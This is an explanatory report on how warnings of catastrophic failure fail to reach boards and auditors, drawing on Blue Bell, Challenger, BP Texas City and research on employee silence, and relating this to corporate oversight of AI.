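# Why boards and auditors miss warnings of catastrophic failure, and what this means for overseeing AI

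## What boards and auditors do, and what they can see

A company's board of directors appoints and supervises its top managers. Its external auditor, an outside accounting firm usually paid by the company, gives an opinion on its financial statements. Investors, regulators and the public count on both to catch serious trouble that managers have missed, played down or caused. Yet before many corporate disasters, an employee, an inspector or a laboratory had seen the problem, and the board or the auditor did nothing, sometimes because nobody had told them. The same weakness matters for companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI), where directors may be unable to check the technology themselves.

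On January 20 and 24, 2014, an outside laboratory told the ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries that samples from its Oklahoma plant had tested positive for listeria, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections. The board met on January 29, and the minutes don't mention the results. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), Blue Bell had ten positive listeria tests that year, but its directors discussed food safety only once, in September, when the vice president of operations told them that a recent sanitation audit by an outside firm "went well".

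On February 13, 2015, Texas health officials notified Blue Bell of positive tests that South Carolina's health department had brought to their attention. The board met six days later and again did not discuss listeria. A limited recall began on February 23, and on February 25 the directors heard about the problem for the first time. They left the response to managers. A month later they passed a resolution expressing support for the chief executive and the staff, and on April 20 the company recalled everything it made. The final count in CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Blue Bell Creameries Products (Final Update)*, from the US public health agency, is ten people ill in four states, all of them in hospital, and three deaths, all in Kansas. (The court's opinion has eight ill, because it covers only Kansas and Texas.)

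These facts come from a shareholder's complaint and the company records behind it. No trial had tested them, and at that stage of the lawsuit the court had to accept them and draw inferences in the shareholder's favour. But they are unusually specific because the shareholder had obtained the board's minutes. The court let the suit go ahead, reasoning that directors must at least try in good faith to have a system that brings such risks to their attention.

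Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, written procedures and an outside laboratory, and state and federal inspectors had recorded faults in its plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into cartons and standing water on the floor. But according to the complaint, the company had no system for getting this information to its directors. No board committee oversaw food safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, and no rule required managers to pass on important safety reports.

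### What a board does and how it learns things

Directors delegate the daily running of a company to its executives, known as management. They decide how much risk the company should take and supervise the results, and they do this part-time. Most boards of US listed companies have eight to 12 directors and three or four committees, according to *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. According to Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index* (2025), boards in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, met an average of 7.1 times a year, down from 8.1 a decade earlier. About a third met five times or fewer.

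Directors do work between meetings. In a 2025 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), independent directors spent more than 300 hours a year on board work, up from fewer than 250 ten years before. That is only seven or eight weeks of full-time work, and independent directors in the S&P 500 sit on about two public company boards on average.

Most directors are also outsiders by design. Spencer Stuart classes 86% of S&P 500 directors as independent, which under stock exchange rules means roughly that they have no close tie to the company. Independence makes it easier to challenge a chief executive, but it also means that directors know less about the company. On 65% of these boards the chief executive is the only director who is not independent, so the only director with first-hand knowledge of the company is often the one the others are there to supervise. The chief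 executive also chairs the board at 39% of the companies. Blue Bell's chief executive became chairman in 2014, the year of the ten positive tests.

The other directors therefore learn nearly everything they know from papers and presentations that managers have prepared. In a survey by the magazine Corporate Board Member, 53% of directors said they do not often receive real-time data between meetings. "Real-time data" could mean many things, and these are directors' own impressions, but the answer is consistent with how often boards meet. A board that meets every seven weeks or so learns of most events after the fact. A director can ask for more, visit a plant or hire an adviser, but the information that would give her a reason to do so would normally have to come from the same managers.

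### The audit committee and the risk committee

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees. Every S&P 500 board has an audit committee, which has 4.5 members and meets 8.1 times a year on average, more often than the full board. The New York Stock Exchange sets the committee's duties for listed companies, which appear in its *Text of the Proposed Rule Changes*. The committee helps the board oversee the financial statements, legal compliance, and the work of the internal and external auditors. It must also discuss the company's policies for assessing and managing risk, but the chief executive and senior managers remain responsible for doing so. The exchange's commentary on this duty focuses on "major financial risk exposures".

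Some of these duties let the committee get information without going through the chief executive. It must meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the external auditor, because separate meetings may bring out problems that a joint one would not. It must ask the external auditor about any limits on access to information and any significant disagreements with managers. It must also maintain procedures for whistle-blowers, according to a guide for audit committees by EY, a large accounting firm. The required procedures cover complaints about accounting and auditing, so an employee worried about dirty equipment or how an AI model behaves can use them to reach the committee only if the company has chosen to extend them.

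Only 11% of S&P 500 boards have a separate risk committee. Most of these are in finance, where regulators require them, while just 1% of information technology boards have one. Elsewhere, the audit committee or the whole board oversees risk. Since 59% of audit committee chairs have a financial background, a hazard unrelated to accounting may well go to people recruited for their knowledge of accounting. The share of boards with a standing science and technology committee has risen from 9% in 2015 to 18%.

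### Internal audit and external audit

Internal audit is a unit inside the company that checks its controls and reports to both a board committee and management. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) dates the practice to the 1930s and describes it as standard at listed firms, financial companies and public bodies. The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function, and gives newly listed companies a year to comply. A company may hire an outside firm to do the work, but not the firm that audits its accounts.

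Internal audit differs from other departments in its reporting line. The board, usually through the audit committee, hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the work plan and budget, and can meet the head without managers present. This is the main official way for a warning to reach the board when a manager would rather not pass it on. But internal auditors spend most of their time on what the approved plan contains, and Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that these auditors may lack expertise in technical risks, which is why companies also bring in outside specialists.

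The external auditor gives an opinion on a company's financial statements, so a hazard in a factory concerns the auditor chiefly where it could change the accounts. Under a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule, the audit committee of a listed company must itself appoint, pay and oversee the auditor, so that managers do not choose who checks their accounts. The money still comes from the company. Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* gives the rule's wording, and *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), shows that it was still in force in June 2026.

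People also use the word "audit" for checks of things other than a company's accounts. The check that "went well" at Blue Bell was a sanitation audit by a food-safety contractor. In AI, "external auditor" can mean a specialist firm that tests models. Directors who hear that something has passed an audit need to know what kind of audit it was and what it covered.

### The three lines

Companies commonly arrange these roles in what risk managers call the three lines. The standard description is the *Three Lines Model* (2020, updated September 2024) from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's own body. The first line is the people in the business who make and sell the product and manage its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance, security or quality, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of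 the other two. The board sits above all three, and outside assurers such as the accounting firm stand beside them.

At an ice-cream maker, the plant managers would be the first line and a food-safety department the second. Internal audit, the third, would check whether the department's testing worked and whether anyone acted on the results. All three lines work at the same time, so a problem does not have to pass through them in order.

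Second-line staff, including chief risk officers, belong to management and, according to the IIA, "are never fully independent" of it, whatever the reporting lines. Outsiders tend to miss this, partly because some chief risk officers report directly to the board. In the arrangement that Campos and colleagues recommend to AI developers, the central risk function also prepares the risk information that senior managers and directors read. The IIA says the most objective assurance comes from internal audit. Internal auditors wrote that, so it is sensible to discount it a little, but independence still depends on who can hire and fire whom.

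### The path of a warning

A warning sign is any observation before a failure that, understood and acted on, could have prevented the failure or made it smaller. To do any good it has to get through five steps:

1. Someone notices it. This is rarely a senior person, since the people who create and observe risks tend to work several levels below the top.
2. Someone reports it to a person with more authority to act, which is called escalation.
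3. Managers pass it on, through as many layers as the company has, until it reaches the board, a committee or an auditor.
4. The directors or auditors understand it, including how serious it is.
5. Someone with the power to change things acts.

A failure at any one step is enough to lose the warning. At Blue Bell, the laboratory noticed the problem and reported it, and the results reached the chief executive and the vice president of operations. These executives did not pass the results on to the directors, which was a failure at the third step. The directors heard in late February 2015, but the fifth step was also weak, because they handed the matter back to the managers who had kept it from them.

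A chain like this is fragile because every step has to work. If each of the five steps worked 90% of the time, all five would work only about 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). The 90% is invented and real steps are not independent, so this is only an illustration. A manager who softens a report at the third step makes it harder to understand at the fourth, and an employee who has seen earlier reports get no response may skip the second.

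Managers have to filter what they send to the board, because directors who meet seven times a year cannot read every laboratory result. But the managers who decide what is important enough for the board are also the people whose performance it judges. Internal audit, private sessions with the auditors and whistle-blower channels exist so that a warning can still reach the board if one manager's report is blocked. Blue Bell's directors learned of the listeria only after a warning from outside the company, passed from South Carolina's health department to Texas's, had forced the issue.

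### Companies that build AI and companies that buy it

The path differs depending on whether a company makes AI or uses it. Campos and colleagues define frontier AI as models and other advances that push the limits of current technology. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Far more companies use AI they buy from others. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, sorts companies into those whose whole business is AI, those that have it in their core operations, those that use it in a high-risk area and those that use it for routine work.

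In this report, an evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it will help someone break into a computer network. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools on its own to carry out a task in many steps, so its mistakes can be actions as well as wrong answers.

At an AI developer, a warning usually starts with the staff who run the evaluations or watch the agents at work. As with a positive listeria test, a technical person sees an alarming evaluation result first, and someone else has to decide whether to report it to more senior people. The evaluation result is harder to interpret, because a director knows what listeria does to people but may have no idea what a given test score implies.

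The Abu Dhabi company G42 has committed to sharing detailed results of its capability evaluations, at least every six months, with its "Frontier AI Governance Board" and its executive leadership committee. The governance board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, all of them managers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) nonetheless treats this as reporting to "the Board and senior management" and gives it half marks. Nothing in the passage it cites provides for sending the results to G42's directors, so on the five-step path these reports have not yet got past management.

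Outside testers examine developers' models. Gomez and colleagues list evaluations by the research organisations METR and Apollo Research and by the security company Irregular, but found little evidence, as of December 2025, that outside assurance extends to company-wide governance and controls. Whether a bad result would reach the board depends on that governance and those controls.

When a company buys its AI from a supplier, warnings have further to travel to reach its board. The company's staff can see the system misbehave in their own work. For example, a bank's loan officers may notice refusals that make no sense. But the supplier holds the evaluations and most of the knowledge of what the model does elsewhere. A warning that begins at the supplier has to pass through the supplier's managers, reach the company, and then pass through the company's own managers before its directors can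 hear of it.

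## How warning signs build up before a disaster

Inspectors recorded condensation and standing water in Blue Bell's plants for years before the recall. Each fault could look like an ordinary maintenance problem. Accident researchers similarly find that, in many industries, evidence of danger appears in small pieces over a long time, and the people who see each piece have some reason to think it is normal.

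### The incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner gave this process its best-known description. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared the public inquiries into three accidents. At Aberfan in Wales a colliery waste tip slid onto a school (1966), at Hixon in England a train hit a heavy road transporter on a level crossing (1968), and on the Isle of Man fire destroyed the Summerland leisure centre (1973). Turner divided the history of a disaster into six stages:

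1. Normal starting point. People share beliefs about the hazards around them, and they have laws, rules and habits to match.
2. Incubation period. Events that contradict those beliefs pile up, and nobody notices them or understands what they mean.
3. Precipitating event. Something happens that nobody can ignore, such as a fire or an explosion.
4. Onset. The precautions fail and the harm follows.
5. Rescue and salvage. People deal with the emergency, using whatever explanation they have at the time.
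6. Readjustment. An inquiry sits, and people change their beliefs and rules to fit what they have learned.

Turner extended the analysis in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which drew on British inquiries from an 11-year period. He defined a disaster partly by the collapse of precautions that people had accepted as adequate. On this view, a company in the second stage can follow all its own rules and still be in danger, because the rules are based on a mistaken understanding of the hazard.

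Three features recurred in the inquiries. People inside the institution held rigid beliefs, they focused on "decoy" problems that were real but less dangerous, and officials neglected complaints from outsiders. Three years before the slide at Aberfan, for example, the local council had written to the National Coal Board about coal waste being tipped behind the school.

Turner worked backwards from disasters and had no comparison group of organisations where contradictory events built up for years without a disaster. He could therefore describe what an incubation period looks like, but not estimate how often one ends in disaster.

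### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a single case, the Challenger disaster, in much more detail. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. NASA's requirements did not allow hot gas to damage either ring.

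On several earlier flights, gas had got past the first ring or burned part of it away. In an interview for Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that engineers examined the first case, thought they understood it and accepted it, and that the next launch went well. A few flights later the damage came back, but the second ring held. NASA waived the requirement and kept flying while staff worked on the joint without much urgency, since even the worst erosion so far had not caused a failure.

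In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake that involved no misconduct. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to treat a departure from their own safety rules as normal because earlier departures ended well. They compare each new case with the last one they accepted instead of with the original standard. Vaughan describes "an incremental descent into poor judgment" in a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reproduces.

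Her explanation replaced an earlier one. Until 1996, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, social scientists mostly blamed groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts. The two explanations call for different remedies. If groupthink was the problem, someone should have encouraged dissent at the meeting the night before the launch. If Vaughan is right, the standard had already been slipping for years, and a dissenter would have had to argue against a long record of decisions that everyone in the room regarded as sound engineering.

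The shuttle also had so many anomalies that no single one stood out, including O-ring erosion. NASA treated the shuttle as operational although it was experimental, and as Vaughan explains in *System Effects*, many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold might stop the O-rings from sealing. They did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. But better evidence was available from earlier flights. The presidential commission on the accident later found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The people discussing the launch had compared only the flights with damage, which showed no obvious link to temperature.

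The space shuttle returned safely from 24 flights before Challenger was lost on the 25th. Those successes were fairly weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, though they must have been reassuring. Even if one launch in 25 ended in disaster, a run of 24 successes would happen about 38% of the time (0.96^24 ≈ 0.38).

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not, like the shuttle flights with damaged O-rings. In an experiment reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to evaluate the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings: the mission succeeded, a design flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived by luck, or the same flaw destroyed the spacecraft. People rated the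 manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and lower when the spacecraft was lost.

Another experiment put participants in charge of a vehicle on Mars that faced a dust storm. They could drive on and risk losing it, or stop. Everyone saw the same data on how often such vehicles failed. One group also read about near misses, in which the vehicle had come through earlier storms unharmed (electronic companion to Dillon and Tinsley). People in that group were more willing to drive on.

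Dillon and Tinsley explain this by separating felt risk from calculated risk. The participants had the failure rate in front of them, and the extra paragraph gave them little reason to revise it, but they felt safer and acted on that feeling. Outside the laboratory, managers don't know the true failure rate, so a run of lucky escapes gives them some evidence about it, though the shuttle arithmetic suggests that evidence is weak. The tasks were also short and hypothetical, so I would trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

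The way people describe a near miss also affects how cautious they are afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur became complacent, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. A manager who writes "no injuries, no lost production" therefore encourages complacency, even if the report is accurate.

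### Texas City: good injury figures at a dangerous refinery

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a processing unit when a tower overfilled. Flammable liquid escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. The explosion and fire killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency.

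People at BP had warnings before the explosion at the company's Texas City refinery. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (CSB, 2007) lists several, including a 2002 study that warned of a possible major incident at the site, a 2003 audit that called the condition of the plant "poor", and the naming of "Texas City kills someone" as a key risk for 2005.

Meanwhile, BP's injury rates were falling. At the CSB's urging, BP set up and paid for an outside inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel. Its members and staff interviewed more than 700 people and concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of process safety.

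Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment through inspection, maintenance, alarms and good design. Injury rates measure personal safety well but are almost no help in judging the risk of an explosion, because explosions are too rare to affect the rate in a normal year. A refinery can therefore reduce falls while its pipes corrode, which makes the injury rate what Turner called a decoy.

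The Baker Panel obtained both kinds of figures:

| | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury results reported to BP's board committee (whole company) | 20% fewer cases with days off work, relative to hours worked | 16% improvement in injury frequency | 6% improvement in injury frequency |
| Leaks at Texas City | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue inspections at Texas City | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |

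Leaks, which the panel counts under "loss of containment" (any unplanned escape of material), rose by about half in two years. The trend in overdue inspections is less clear. They fell in 2003 and rose again in 2004, but stayed below the 2002 level, and BP's 2002 figures lack a full breakdown by type of equipment. Someone looking for reassurance could have found it in the process safety figures too.

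BP had an earlier warning in 2000, when three serious incidents struck its complex at Grangemouth, Scotland, within two weeks. Nobody was badly hurt, which British regulators attributed to luck. Their report, published in August 2003, criticised BP for drawing conclusions about major hazards from its lost-time accident rate. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration similarly concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, according to a CSB investigator in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. It carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

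The BP board committee responsible for process safety did receive reports on it. Management named it as one of three key risks in the report for 2000, and wrote a year later that plant integrity needed "continuing attention". The report for 2004 described "widespread tolerance of non-compliance" with basic safety rules and no material improvement since 2003. But managers had combined the figures from many sites, so no single refinery's results stood out by the time the figures reached the top of the company.

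In mid-2003 managers told the committee that they would start monitoring leaks and overdue inspections. None of the later reports that the panel examined discussed the company's performance on either measure, which seems to me the most telling detail. A director who kept a list of management's promises would have known to ask about both.

The Baker Panel found a "substantial gulf" between BP's process safety performance and the company's perception of it. It concluded that the board had not ensured, "as a best practice", that managers put an effective process safety system in place. This conclusion is milder than it sounds, because the panel's charter ruled out assigning blame, its members never met the board, and they said they were not alleging a breach of legal duty.

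The CSB's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said in a speech reported by Claims Journal's *U.S. Regulator* (2007) that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and risk information. The first would be a failure by the managers who prepared the information, and the second a failure by the directors who received it. The committee's papers suggest some of both, since directors had general warnings but lacked the numbers that would have pointed to Texas City. The remedies in the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* included a new BP director with expertise in process safety.

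### Signs that look clear only afterwards

Those warnings are obvious to anyone who knows about the explosion. The Baker Panel admitted that it was reading BP's internal reports with "20/20 hindsight". The main objection to the literature on warning signs is that hindsight makes them look clearer than they were at the time, and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this effect directly.

In the first experiment in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003), students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage plus a final sentence that gave one of four possible outcomes as the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

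Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across different events and groups of students, and in every one, students who thought the reported outcome had happened rated it more likely. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, even though most of the reported endings were false.

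Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among students given no ending and 4.11 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Accident investigators similarly know the outcome when they pick out the crucial memo.

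Asking people to set the outcome aside barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average gap was still 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed what others who did not know the outcome had answered, and overestimated by 8.7 points. Courts and inquiries face a similar task when they ask what directors should have realised.

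Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations), and two failures. Both failures combined the experiment with questions about depression and may share participants, so they may be only one piece of evidence. On the related question of blame, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues' *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* repeated an older experiment, and its 692 participants rated the same decision as worse when it turned out badly.

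### Why most alarms are false

People looking back on a disaster also overlook the warnings that came to nothing. Suppose a company's staff file 1,000 reports of concerns a year, and two of them are about a fault that will lead to a catastrophe. The company's screening process is good, flagging 90% of the reports that matter and wrongly flagging only 5% of the others.

- Real warnings flagged: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8
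- False alarms flagged: 0.05 × 998 = 49.9
- Total flagged: about 52
- Share of flags that are real: 1.8 / 51.7 ≈ 3.5%

In this invented example, managers receive a flag every week, and more than 96% of the flags are false because harmless reports outnumber dangerous ones by 499 to one. Catching every real warning would raise the share of flags that are real to only 3.9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 15%. The scale is plausible. For 2003, BP counted 37 major incidents and 402 "high potential" ones involving the integrity of its equipment, across the whole company.

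Suppose two of 1,000 reports warned of a catastrophe. To judge fairly whether the company should have acted on them, an investigator must also check how many of the other 998 used equally alarming language and what the company did about those. Leaks also rose at BP's Toledo refinery from 2003 to 2005, reaching 99 in a year when no other BP refinery in the US except Texas City had more than 17, but Toledo had no explosion comparable to Texas City's in that period.

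Boards have less of an excuse than the same arithmetic first suggests. A flagged report carries a 3.5% chance of catastrophe, which is 17 times the chance for an average report and far too high to ignore. If investigating a real warning would prevent the catastrophe, investigating every flag is worthwhile as long as the catastrophe would cost more than about 29 times as much as one investigation. A refinery explosion would easily cost that much. It would be absurd to shut the plant for every flag, since that would mean about 50 pointless shutdowns a year, but it would be reasonable to send an engineer to look.

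A second check helps a great deal. If the engineer is as accurate as the first screen and makes her mistakes independently of it, she would confirm about four flags a year, and about 39% of those would be real. Directors who meet seven times a year could discuss four cases properly. However, the two checks together would miss nearly twice as many real warnings as the first alone (0.38 a year instead of 0.2). If the engineer shares the screen's assumptions, as happened with NASA's staff, her agreement is much weaker evidence that a flag is real.

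A warning somewhere in a company is weak evidence against its board, because most large companies could produce a worrying memo about almost anything. The evidence is stronger if someone had identified the danger in writing beforehand, if the same fault was reported repeatedly, or if a check the board had heard about later lapsed. BP's record has all three. The signs at Blue Bell were even clearer, because a positive listeria test in an ice cream plant can be understood without hindsight.

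## Why employees do not report problems

At Blue Bell the laboratory reported its results, and at Texas City an auditor wrote the word "poor". Often, though, the person who notices a problem tells nobody with the authority to fix it. Psychologists began to study this reluctance in laboratories around 1970, and management researchers later asked employees about it.

### The reluctance to carry bad news

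The psychologists Rosen and Tesser called people's reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, for keeping "Mum" about "Undesirable Messages". *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes Rosen and Tesser's 1970 experiment. While each of 36 participants was busy with a dummy task, a second experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was absent, should call home. Some heard that the news was good and others that it was bad. Both experimenters then left, supposedly to look for the absent participant, who was secretly working for the researchers and soon walked in.

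Nearly everyone (35 of 36) told the newcomer that there was a message. When the news was good, 82% said it was good. When it was bad, only 26% said it was bad, even though the newcomer asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

The participants had not caused the news, and they had no job or promotion to lose by passing it on. There were 36 of them, so each percentage depends on a handful of people, but other researchers have found the same pattern in quite different settings. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports a 1979 test in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders were more likely to return cards with good news than cards with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

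In 1972 Tesser, Rosen and a colleague ran a variation, which Head and colleagues also describe. A participant sat in a waiting room with two people, one of whom was expecting news. Both left, the participant heard the news, and one of them returned. When the person expecting the news returned, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When the other person returned, 85% of participants told the whole story, whether the news was good or bad. People therefore seem to talk more freely about a problem with someone it doesn't affect. A technician may tell everyone at lunch that the tests look bad but say nothing to the manager responsible for them.

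Researchers disagree about why people hesitate to share bad news. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, gives two explanations. Messengers may want to spare themselves the discomfort of upsetting someone, or they may fear that the recipient will think less of them. Most of the studies Dibble reviewed favour the second. The difference matters because an anonymous reporting channel would remove the fear of being disliked but not the wish to avoid causing distress. The postcards are weak evidence against the second explanation, since nobody needed to know who had returned a card.

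Dibble also ran new experiments in which participants gave someone a score on a fake test. In one, with 165 participants, people took longer to deliver a low score than a high one, whether the recipient was a close friend or a stranger. Another, with 114 participants, added a middling score, and the delay grew steadily as the scores fell. This makes it unlikely that people are merely eager to share good news. Videotapes from the first experiment showed that messengers questioned whether the test was valid only when the score was low. An employee who reports a bad result may do the same, giving her manager a reason to ignore it.

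People do deliver bad news when it is clearly their job. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who had to pass budget decisions to subordinates, and they delivered refusals in person more often than by memo or telephone. The students were role-playing, and they were passing news down the hierarchy, which is easier than passing it up. But the contrast with the earlier experiments suggests that a company should make a named person responsible for reporting each hazard and not rely on whoever notices it.

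### Organizational silence

The laboratory studies concern one messenger at a time. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, use that term for most of a workforce withholding information about problems. Their explanation starts with senior managers.

In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken trace employees' silence to two causes. Managers fear negative feedback, particularly from subordinates, because it threatens their credibility. Many managers also believe, without saying so, that employees are out for themselves, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. These managers do not ask for criticism, and when they receive it they attribute it to self-interest or ignorance.

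Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless. Their conclusion may be exaggerated. If someone objects to a plan and then misses a promotion, colleagues may assume the objection was the cause and spread the story. Managers take the lack of complaints for agreement and see no reason to change. Morrison and Milliken expect the problem to be worse in companies with many layers of hierarchy, a low-cost strategy, or a top team that has been together for a long time.

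Morrison and Milliken assembled this theory from earlier research and did not test it in the paper. It does fit a survey they cite of 845 line managers by the magazine Industry Week, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

### What employees say about keeping quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for a business degree. They worked in consulting, finance, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and had been in their jobs for four years on average. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said they were not.

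The interviewers sorted the reasons into eight groups. Most people gave more than one.

| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| Hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
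| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Concern about harming someone else | 20% |
| Distant or unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

Only nine interviewees mentioned punishment. A rule against dismissing employees who report problems would help those nine, but it would not stop colleagues from treating someone as a complainer or persuade the ten who expected to be ignored to speak up. Several interviewees said they could not do their work without other people's goodwill. Milliken and colleagues argue that an employee with a bad label loses this goodwill. People stop sharing information and cooperating with her, which harms her work and then her career.

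The 85% is the share of interviewees who had ever kept quiet about an issue. The interviewers did not count how often the same people had spoken up, so the figure gives no estimate of how many warnings a company loses. Many of the issues would also not have interested a board as warning signs. The most common was the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), and 27.5% of the interviewees mentioned pay. The issues closest to warnings were problems with how the organisation worked (35%) and ethical or fairness issues (20%). The sample was small, fairly young and made up of volunteers who answered from memory.

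Of the 34 employees who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. This may be the finding most relevant to disasters, because when several people know about a problem, each can assume that someone else has reported it, or take the others' silence as a sign that reporting is unwise.

False alarms further discourage employees from speaking up. Most alarming reports come to nothing, so an employee who files them will nearly always turn out to be wrong and will damage their reputation, while the benefit of preventing a rare disaster goes mostly to other people.

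### Unspoken rules

Some employees keep quiet without weighing any of this. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation and a survey, of the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's summary of the paper, lists five:

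- The boss identifies with the way things are done, and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up has bad consequences for your career.

According to the same summary, these beliefs helped explain silence beyond what other known factors could. They can keep employees silent without any conscious fear. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the researchers as saying that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place".

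Rules against raising a problem without a solution, without solid data or over the boss's head are reasonable in ordinary office life. Busy managers are glad when people bring solutions, and going over someone's head is often bad manners. But the rule about solid data is particularly damaging to warnings, because early evidence of a rare hazard is nearly always thin. The engineers who worried about Challenger's O-rings in the cold had good reason for concern but poor data, and an employee following the rule in that position would wait. The rule about not going over the boss's head blocks a warning whenever the boss is part of the problem.

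Employees bring these beliefs from earlier jobs, so even a good manager who says her door is open may hear little. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three later studies by Morrison, See and Pan: an experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. The studies found that feeling powerless played a key role in employees' silence. If so, showing employees that a junior person's report has changed something will do more to encourage them to speak up than telling them the door is open.

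### Do hotlines work?

The usual remedy is a hotline, which lets employees report by telephone, web form or email without going through their boss. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to accept anonymous complaints from whistle-blowers. Prosecutors and judges may treat a company more leniently if it has a working hotline.

In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested whether the hotlines worked. An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), gives more detail. Soltes drew 250 companies at random from 685 large and medium-sized US firms and sent them four questions over two months. In one, a city council member wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school, and the council could later vote on the company's zoning. The others concerned holding back invoices, harassment and discrimination.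 Soltes gave each company two weeks to answer, and separately tested the phone lines and web addresses.

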